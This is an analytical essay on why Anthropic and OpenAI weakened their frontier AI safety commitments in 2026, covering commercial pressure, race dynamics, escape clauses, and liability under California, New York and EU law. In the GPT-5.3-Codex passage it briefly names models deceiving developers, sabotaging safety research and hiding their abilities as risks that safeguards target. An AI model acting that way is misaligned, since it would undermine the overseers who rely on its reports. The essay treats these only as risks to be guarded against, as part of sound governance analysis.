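The LessWrong commenter aysja drew the opposite lesson from Karnofsky's account, arguing that if the prospect of a costly pause created pressure to misrepresent risk, that should cast serious doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself. In aysja's view, the pressure came from the company's reluctance to accept the consequences of its promise, and its solution was to "simply remove the consequences", even though the conflict between commercial success and safety would grow as models improved. Another commenter compared the promise to nuclear deterrence, which works only if others believe that a country will retaliate even when it no longer benefits from doing so.

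Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives. He wrote that people often find it hard to admit they were wrong, and that this does not show that an organization's governance has failed. That is a fair defense of Anthropic's leaders, but it does little to weaken the case for outside assessors, who could help with either kind of pressure.

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a LessWrong post about New York's AI law, notes that aviation, nuclear engineering and pharmaceuticals all require external verification because internal pressures make self-certification unreliable. Another post, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, argues for the same approach at OpenAI. According to that post, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the system card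 for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

Anthropic accepts much of this in principle. In version 3.4 of its policy, it says it is probably best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

In February, Karnofsky gave several reasons for not requiring regular outside review immediately. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could make public judgments that Anthropic would struggle to rebut without revealing secrets. Anthropic had run only a partial pilot, on one of its four kinds of threat. Impartial reviewers were also hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have social ties to AI safety organizations and may become major donors to them, while government agencies might not want to comment publicly on one company's practices. He hoped that promising review at a high threshold would encourage suitable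 organizations to develop, though he thought a lower threshold would have been better.

These are good reasons to choose reviewers carefully and start with pilots, but they also show how easily a developer could influence its reviewer. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting companies choose their own auditors and proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated the risk could lose money.

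Even an impartial assessor would solve only part of the problem. If an outsider had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would still have lacked the safeguards and thought a pause unwise, so it could have accepted the finding and changed the policy. Someone outside the company would also need the power to enforce the automatic consequence.

Karnofsky replies more broadly that a stricter commitment is not necessarily less reckless. He would be more convinced that it is if pausing were clearly the best way to reduce risk, but he thinks a flexible policy leaves Anthropic better able to reduce it. He expects a company that cares little about safety to abandon a strict promise once it becomes hard to keep. He concedes that flexibility also lets a company do nothing, and he relies on committed staff and on outsiders who compare the quality of companies' reports to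 prevent this. This is a reasonable plan for a company with many such staff, but outsiders have to trust that those staff will prevail when safety requires sacrifices.

### How ambiguity and competition contribute

The distortion Karnofsky describes depends on ambiguous evidence and a burdensome consequence. If a test showed with 99 percent confidence that a model was dangerous, even an assessor facing a loss of 90 would declare that the model had crossed the threshold. When the required safeguards are a light burden, a company can apply them as a precaution, much as Anthropic did with ASL-3.

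Poor tests alone would lead assessors to overestimate risk in some cases and underestimate it in others, but when finding a model dangerous would hurt the company, assessors are pushed toward finding it safe. Competition accounts for much of that harm, though a pause of several years would hurt even a company with no rivals. Competition also does not explain why Anthropic had promised safeguards it could not build in time.

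Anthropic's research threshold has since provided a partial test of his argument. Under the old policy, a model that doubled the pace of AI progress would have required safeguards that Anthropic did not expect to have. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold calls for more security work, monitoring and outside review, but no pause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told prospective investors it had determined it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

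Anthropic thus declared the threshold crossed on the basis of a forecast, as one would expect if a company needed less proof when the declaration had milder consequences. But since July the policy had explicitly allowed for expected progress, and the evidence of acceleration had grown stronger. Anthropic also made the declaration in a prospectus, where companies have legal reasons to disclose risks and investors might welcome news of faster research.

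## The argument that commercial and competitive pressure drove the change

Critics and defenders of Anthropic's rewrite both point to competition. Critics say developers loosened their promises to protect revenue, fundraising and stock offerings. Defenders make a collective action argument that if a careful company slows down alone, less careful ones take the lead, so loosening its promise can make the world safer. The two explanations are hard to separate because a developer that runs short of money also loses the lead.

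### The commercial explanation

While its models are far from the threshold, a company gives up almost nothing by promising to pause. The promise also helps it recruit people who worry about safety and gives it something to show governments. The sacrifice comes when a model gets close, and by early 2026 Karnofsky thought Anthropic might soon face a pause lasting years.

Anthropic had a great deal to lose from such a pause. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If a standing promise to stop had lowered that valuation by a tenth, shareholders would have lost about $150 billion.

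People who have worked at Anthropic have described commercial pressure there. A week before the company rewrote its policy, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amodei had admitted struggling to balance safety with profits. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned that month, spoke of constant pressure to "set aside what matters most" (Semafor, *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'*, 2026). Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI and resigned in September, thought both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety, Fortune (2026) reported. These remarks are evidence of pressure, but none of the three people was describing how Anthropic drafted its new policy, so they don't show what the pressure changed.

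Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives more direct evidence. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he wanted the most risk reduction Anthropic could get "per unit of business pain". He feared that safeguards that hurt the business a lot for a modest benefit would tie up the staff who cared most about safety, tempt everyone else to follow only the letter of the rules, and provoke a backlash. He added in a footnote that Anthropic would not be competitive if it treated business needs as worth almost nothing compared with risk reduction. So he did consider the effect on the business, but he says he did so because he thought it would reduce risk, which is the collective action argument.

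### The collective action argument

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this argument in an interview with TIME in February 2026. Futurism quotes him as saying that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He expected that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, its own models would add no risk, but it would "lose relevance as an innovator who understands the frontier". He denied that the change was a U-turn, and said that Anthropic would do as well or better if all its competitors were openly doing the right thing about catastrophic risk.

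An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful company is first to build very powerful AI and 20 percent if a less careful rival is. If the careful company keeps going, it has a 50 percent chance of being first, so the overall risk is 15 percent. If it pauses, its chance of being first falls to 10 percent, and the overall risk rises to 19 percent. The table also gives the results of changing one assumption at a time.

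| Assumption | Risk if the careful company continues | Risk if it pauses |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 15% | 19% |
| Racing makes the careful company less careful, raising its own risk from 10% to 18% | 19% | 19% |
| Rivals race less hard after a pause, lowering their risk from 20% to 15% | 15% | 14.5% |

In the second row, racing eliminates the advantage of having the careful company in front. A commenter on Karnofsky's post made this point without numbers. The commenter argued that "cautious" describes how a developer behaves rather than an inherent quality, so a developer that moves as fast as it can to keep up with a reckless one is no longer cautious in any useful sense.

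In the third row, a pause helps because rivals respond to it. Karnofsky thought that in the political climate of early 2026, a pause would instead make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and probably help its rivals raise money and hire. He also thought a company has more credibility proposing that everyone stop when it is winning.

Karnofsky goes further and denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer a joint pause but each does better by racing whatever the others do. He argues that some companies close to the frontier would treat another's pause as an opportunity. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also exploit anyone who cooperates, so this alone does not show that the race is different. It is different only if some companies would rather keep going than join a pause that bound everyone. If so, no voluntary promise would bring them in, however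 Anthropic worded it, and only governments could stop them.

The argument has persuaded some people outside Anthropic. The AI safety researcher davidad, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024 as steps toward an international agreement, but that by 2026 racing gave most people alive the best chance of a good outcome. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but he also considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, given the company's goals.

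The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that a company that believes the race goes better if it takes part can never decide to leave. Karnofsky says he can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and that he has listed them in a private document. He won't turn them into a commitment because they depend on politics and on who would find the evidence convincing. That is a reasonable worry about commitments, but outsiders can't verify that the list exists.

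### Escape clauses from 2023 to 2026

Concern about rivals dates from the start of the frameworks. In September 2023, METR warned that the frameworks might slow cautious developers while incautious ones rushed ahead, and suggested an escape clause with strict conditions. A company could keep scaling if it believed that other developers' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would have to say openly that its own scaling was no longer safe, and keep working with governments on limits for every developer, including itself.

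Anthropic's first policy, published the same month, had a narrower exception for extreme emergencies. The commenter aysja quotes another line from that policy, in which Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it "acceptable" for its own models to pose a catastrophic risk. This comes close to rejecting the collective action argument outright.

The second policy accepted it. Under the clause Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The stated reason was that Anthropic's "incremental risk" would then be small. OpenAI's April 2025 provision is stricter about timing because it applies only after a rival has released its model.

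| Provision | When the company may go ahead | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Others' scaling poses unacceptable risk and no other remedy is left | Tell employees, the board and governments that its own scaling is unsafe |
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly | Consult governments |
| Anthropic's second policy, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |
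| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | A rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Confirm and announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk, stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic's third policy, 2026 | No exception needed, since it no longer promises the stronger safeguards alone | If it proceeds despite high risk, compare itself with rivals and describe its efforts to alert the public and encourage regulation |

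These texts show that the collective action argument existed before Anthropic's promise became burdensome in 2026. METR, which sells no models, published the argument in the same month that Anthropic first made the promise. But METR thanked Karnofsky for help with the wording, so its clause and his later defense are not fully independent.

The texts also weaken Anthropic's collective action argument. The 2024 clause already let Anthropic go ahead if rivals were about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The company needed a new policy mainly for cases in which it reached a threshold well before anyone else, or could not honestly call its added risk small. A company with a large lead has the most room to slow down, so the argument is weakest in the cases the old clause did not cover. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint, reading the old clause as an emergency measure, whereas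 Anthropic will now cross thresholds first unless its rivals commit to holding back.

Another reason Karnofsky had for not keeping the clause in reserve was that teams would have had two incompatible plans, one built on the new Roadmap's achievable goals and the other on the old policy's safeguards. Anthropic would have had to tell staff emphatically to ignore the old one. He also thought the time to use the clause might come fairly soon.

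### Whether employees promised a binding pause

How much Anthropic gave up depends partly on what its employees had told people. Habryka says they told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied to keep him from following the Sirens. He had asked because he believed Anthropic had already broken an earlier, vaguer understanding that it would not advance the state of AI. By his account, employees answered that the policy, unlike that understanding, was an explicit commitment he should hold them to. Some also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

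In 2023 a critic complained that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who wrote *RSPs are pauses done right*, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence in which Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy".

After the 2026 rewrite, Hubinger said that Habryka was misusing this exchange. By his account, he had been answering a claim that the policy did not state its conditions, and had never argued that Anthropic could not change them. He added that the strategy had always depended on such policies becoming law, which he now considered extremely unlikely, so people should have less faith in it. Habryka replied by comparing this to a website owner who assures a worried user that the privacy policy clearly forbids sharing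 private messages, then amends the policy a week later and shares them. The assurance was accurate, but the user had wanted to know what would happen to the messages.

Habryka has the better reading of the 2023 exchange, since the critic had asked what Anthropic would actually do. Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic and prefers the new policy, also supports Habryka's wider claim. Thomas considers the Hubinger quotation a poor example but accepts that the first policy's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 suggested a "much more ironclad" commitment than the company now makes. He says this deserves criticism and includes himself among those who acted poorly. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025, guesses that the complaint has some truth but has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

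Anthropic benefited from the impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Mowshowitz, suggested that its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were open to stricter rules. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disputed the effect on regulation, since the company had hoped governments would write such commitments into law. He would not discuss fundraising.

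If commercial pressure drove the change, we would expect the company to keep a promise that attracted recruits while it was easy to keep and drop it when it became hard to keep. But the record would look much the same if the people who made the promise meant it and misjudged the future. Sam Bowman of Anthropic says the company misjudged how favorable the environment would be for policy and coordination. Hubinger publicly predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause, and he and Habryka set up a prediction market on it. That is a small piece of evidence that Hubinger was sincere, since someone who knew the promise was empty would have had little reason to invite that test. The market had fallen to about zero by April 2026.

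### The Pentagon dispute

Futurism reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum on the same Tuesday that Anthropic published its new policy. Hegseth and Amodei were in dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some readers suspected a connection between the ultimatum and the new policy, and the headline of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* mentioned both the rewrite and the Pentagon's threats.

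Anthropic's explanations do not attribute the change to the Pentagon. Kaplan pointed to competitors and the speed of AI progress, and Karnofsky to faults in the old policy that he had been trying to correct for a year. The timing supports these explanations. Thomas recalls that many staff could follow discussion of something like the new policy as early as January 2025, and that many could read drafts close to the final text for at least three months before publication.

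It is also hard to see why dropping a promise to pause training at some future threshold would have placated Hegseth. His dispute with Anthropic was over what the military could do with its models, which the promise didn't restrict. A company trying to placate him would more likely have given way on surveillance and weapons, where Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with standing up for what it believed.

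The dispute may still have had a smaller effect. Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently", so it could have affected when they were published or made directors less willing to accept further business risks. Neither Mowshowitz nor the press reports offer evidence that it did.

### The statement of November 2026

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's stock offering, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized a public statement attacking the company's reputation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet is racing "to build it first". It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

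The signers disagree about much else. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants to halt the race. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also noted that Guillaume Verdon, who promotes building AI faster under the name Beff Jezos, had signed. This range suggests that distrust of Anthropic does not depend on any one view of AI risk. Several signers, including Verdon, run technology companies, so Anthropic is not the only party with a financial interest.

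The statement is an accusation and offers little new evidence about motive. "Quietly" is a poor description of the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and Karnofsky defended at length. It better fits the May 2025 footnote, in which Anthropic narrowed its security standard and called the revision minor.

The charge about branding has more support. In September 2026, when Coxon's resignation brought unwelcome attention before the offering, Anthropic defended itself by citing its Responsible Scaling Policy. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes the policy as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. Anthropic had removed the commitment that best matched that description seven months earlier. If City AM paraphrased the company fairly, Anthropic was still relying on the reputation of a promise it had dropped. Heidy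 Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had expected otherwise in February, when she said the company was shedding a "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing.

### Why motive is not enough

Competitive pressure could account for any loosening by any company in any year, so it may be too general an explanation. Anthropic already had investors and rivals when it made its promise in 2023, so their existence alone cannot explain why it dropped the promise in 2026.

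The promise did become harder to keep as models approached thresholds for which Anthropic had no safeguards. A company under commercial pressure would drop the promises that were hard to keep and retain the easier ones, much as Anthropic did when it kept its ASL-3 protections. But we would expect the same pattern if Karnofsky is right about unachievable safeguards, or if the collective action argument is correct.

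One commenter was astonished that people could discuss the rewrite at such length without mentioning that Amodei stood to become a billionaire from a stock offering, as did Karnofsky, through his wife. Their financial interest is a good reason to check their claims against other evidence, but it does not show that they would have decided differently without it. People with no stake in Anthropic have reached the same conclusion as they did.

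Another commenter pointed out that some of this wealth could fund work on AI safety. Many at Anthropic have pledged to give away most of their money, and by a rough estimate their donations could increase yearly spending in the field about tenfold. Someone could therefore soften a policy to help the stock offering and sincerely believe that this reduced risk. The commenter did not endorse this reasoning and warned that it would be easy to abuse.

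The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2026) found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Because four rivals did the same thing, a shared cause is more likely than a flaw in one company's policy. That cause could be competition, but the companies also share poor tests and the same political climate.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

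Safeguards that embarrass a company without slowing it down are the most useful for distinguishing competitive pressure from commercial pressure. Outside review, for example, takes little time away from training, but an unfavorable review could alarm customers and investors. A developer worried only about losing its lead should accept outside review readily, while one protecting its share price should hesitate. Anthropic's record is mixed. In February it required outside review only in rare cases, for practical reasons that Karnofsky explained, and two months later it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request more.

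A company that believes the collective action argument should also push hard for rules that would bind everyone. The LessWrong commenter I.M.J. McInnis argued that if incentives were forcing Anthropic to abandon things that were good for human survival, it should be "screaming from the rooftops". Mowshowitz thought its leaders had rarely spoken that way, although Semafor reported that Amodei called at Davos in January for regulation that would make leading companies slow down. Anthropic's leaders have since done so more often. In June, the company called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, Amodei and more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary.

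These appeals modestly support the collective action argument, because a company gives up little by asking for an option to slow down. Critics can also reply that an established leader benefits from rules that burden newcomers, and the November statement calls Anthropic's lobbying "self-serving". The evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic supported a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals, such as a limit that only its own models had reached.

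Internal records could reveal more still. A draft that kept the pause until finance staff objected, or a presentation telling investors that the promise was gone, would greatly strengthen the commercial explanation. Board papers that compared the dangers of pausing and continuing, and included a serious assessment of rivals' safeguards, would favor the collective action argument. Anthropic has published no such records.

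Anthropic would face its hardest test if it had a clear lead. A pause would not put a less careful company ahead, at least for a while, and Anthropic's current policy allows for stronger safeguards then. Mowshowitz thought in April that Anthropic was arguably ahead already, and he has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever pauses for an extended period when doing so significantly hurts the company.

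## The argument that companies wanted to avoid legally binding commitments

In 2023, a company that broke its own safety policy risked little more than embarrassment. Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and those that don't can be fined. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027. Precise wording in a framework could help the state prove a violation, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely or promise less.

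Anthropic's first year under its own policy shows why a company might prefer vaguer commitments if they were legally binding. In 2024 the company reported four lapses, including a round of testing that finished three days late. It faced no legal penalty for them, but under California's current rules each could bring a fine of up to $1 million. The amount depends on severity, and Anthropic considered the added risk minimal, so the total would probably be far below $4 million. If the policy had called for testing "regularly" instead of every three months, the late round would not have counted as a lapse. Anthropic also published the list itself, which a company facing fines might be less willing to do.

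Few people argue outright that Anthropic or OpenAI loosened its policy to avoid liability. The explanation is mostly an inference from incentives. Those who come closest to arguing it describe the effects of the law or of vague wording, without claiming to know a company's motive. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, but observed that enforcing the law would penalize the company for making good promises and for admitting that it had not kept them.

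*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps such as pausing development. They warned that such language limits what regulators can verify, but said it might be pragmatic when the science is uncertain.

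### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must describe how they approach ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model.

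SB 53 does not set any capability thresholds. A framework that leaves the decision to officials seems to satisfy the law as well as one that sets an exact score, and is much easier to comply with. A company may also change its framework at any time, including to withdraw a promise it expects to break, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

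The law is firmer about the counterfactual baseline. It excludes a risk if the information behind it is already available in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a danger by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same help.

Legislators softened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

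New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers almost the same subjects. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), differs in requiring a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each one. A company whose framework offered only generalities might therefore break the law even if it followed that framework. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. New York also reduced its penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

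The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria, which are more demanding than the American laws. Measure 4.1 asks for "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk and an explanation of how those thresholds guide decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Measure 4.2 requires a company to base decisions about developing, releasing or using a model on whether its risks are acceptable, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

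| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Main documents | Published framework, report with each new model | The same, with a detailed framework | Framework and model reports for the AI Office |
| Can a company be fined for breaking its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Only if it also breaches the Act |
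| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In both states, only the attorney general can sue a company for violating its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. If a company wrote "we will pause if the risk is unacceptable" and did not pause, a violation would be hard to prove, because the company also decides what risk is acceptable.

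### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. By February 10, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

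The Midas Project read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for any model rated High in cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. It replied that the framework required them only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

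OpenAI's view that the wording was ambiguous has some independent support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that predates the dispute, concluded that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" require the safeguards for large-scale internal use. A footnote added that the text was unclear and that the requirement might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy. The commentary also calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy" on safety, so its reading is unlikely to be an attempt to help the company. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Mowshowitz agreed.

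Even on OpenAI's reading, it could do without the safeguards only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, indicated that the model lacked this ability, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Mowshowitz argued that if OpenAI could not rule out a high level of autonomy, it should have assumed one, since it had applied that rule to cybersecurity. This objection seems stronger than the argument over wording, because OpenAI treated uncertainty about cybersecurity ability as a reason for safeguards but did without them when it was uncertain about autonomy.

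California's Attorney General would not tell Nolan whether the office was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because, in his view, the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and change it when necessary. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have published a revised framework before the release.

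The complaint partly supports the idea that precise promises are risky. If OpenAI had promised only to apply safeguards it considered suitable, its critics would have had little basis for a complaint. But OpenAI's ambiguous wording protected it less than a clear statement that safeguards were required only when both abilities were present, at least from the argument over wording. A careful lawyer would therefore often prefer a narrow promise to a vague one, and narrow promises can be very precise.

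### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic had already separated its legal commitments from its voluntary policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (December 19, 2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic said it would use this framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

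According to version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic kept two documents so that the policy could stay focused on the worst dangers rather than expand to meet every legal duty. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, while SB 53 uses the term for a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. This division might also help explain why version 3.0 dropped nuclear and radiological risks and the passage on cyber operations, since the compliance document already covered all of them. Williams and Freund could not account for these omissions.

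OpenAI followed with its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, three and a half months after the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint became public. The document states that it is the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI said it applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to "specific regulatory obligations". The Preparedness Framework would continue to guide practices that go beyond the law. It can also use its own definition of catastrophic risk and cover models below the legal computing thresholds.

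The timing looks suspicious because OpenAI had to defend itself in February against a complaint over a sentence in the Preparedness Framework, and by June it could cite a different document as the one that bound it in California. But Europe's power to impose fines was due to begin that August, so OpenAI had reason to write such a document even without the complaint.

The wording of OpenAI's policy gives the company considerable discretion. OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts, and it tailors its safeguards to a model "as appropriate". It sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a higher risk tier, but the final decision reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's legal department oversees revisions and helps determine which ones are needed. This does not prove that lawyers chose the vague phrases, and OpenAI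 says it relies on judgment because passing a test does not establish that a model has a dangerous capability.

It is also uncertain how much protection a second document provides. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework arguably fit that description, whatever the companies call them. OpenAI made this argument easier to make by writing that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices and by referring readers to the older one for details of how it makes deployment decisions.

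SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, wherever the company makes them. A company that moves a promise into a voluntary document may therefore avoid liability for breaking it, but not for lying about having kept it.

### Whether the penalties are large enough to matter

Mowshowitz doubted that SB 53's fines could change a large developer's behavior. He wrote that if money were the only concern, he would not have delayed GPT-5.3-Codex by even a day to avoid them. The maximum fine for one violation is about 0.001 percent of what Anthropic raised in its stock offering. A company that loosened its safeguards just to avoid such fines would lose much public trust to save very little money.

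European fines are large enough to matter, with a maximum of €600 million for a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion. A finding that a company broke the law could hurt it more than the fine. Mowshowitz thought the law's main advantage was that "OpenAI appears to have broken the law" is much easier to explain to the public than a dispute about a voluntary framework. Investors would understand it too, which matters to a company preparing to sell shares.

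Companies also face legal exposure from the Federal Trade Commission, whose authority over deceptive business practices does not depend on whether a company calls a promise voluntary. The Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, and it could try the same with safety promises. That would give companies a reason to be careful in every public document, including those they keep separate from their legal frameworks. The Commission's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI, opened in 2026, came too late to explain Anthropic's February rewrite or OpenAI's new 2025 framework, but they could influence the next revisions.

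### Evidence against this explanation

Fear of liability can favor precise thresholds over vague ones. The largest fines are in Europe, where the Code asks for measurable thresholds, so a company worried mainly about those fines should want to define its thresholds more exactly. Companies could also use a free framework template from METR (2025), which is based mainly on the Code and includes sample wording and sections on how a company decides that a risk is acceptable and when it expects to reach higher tiers.

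The Code's influence on OpenAI seems real but limited. The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for loss of control, a risk the Preparedness Framework does not track separately. Yet OpenAI describes its tiers in words, not scores, and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It has no tiers for manipulation because it thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. So far, the legal demand for measurable thresholds has led to more written descriptions of danger, but not to a return to test-linked thresholds.

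Anthropic's support for regulation also counts against the idea that it was trying to avoid legal duties. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and listed among the bill's merits that companies would be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". In a separate policy proposal, Anthropic argued that Congress should not override state laws unless it enacts a rigorous federal regime. A company trying to avoid enforceable commitments would more likely have supported replacing state laws with a weak federal one.

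Anthropic's support has limits, however. When it published its compliance framework, it called for "flexible, lightweight" federal standards. It listed lying about compliance and punishing whistleblowers as offenses, but not failing to follow a framework, so it is less clear that the proposal would penalize a company for breaking its commitments.

The scores from Stelling and colleagues help to roughly separate fear of liability from the difficulty of testing. They calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each point. For analyzing and evaluating risk, it would score only 28 percent, against a median of 17 percent. Even the best existing commitments were weak, as one would expect if nobody knew how to write good ones. For governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them, it would score 75 percent, against a median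 of 20 percent, which shows that companies know how to be specific about governance but most had chosen not to be.

Poor tests cannot explain that gap. Fear of liability might explain it, but so might a lack of interest or a general wish to keep options open. Companies also wrote these frameworks before SB 53 took effect, though some could have anticipated such laws, since California's legislature had considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

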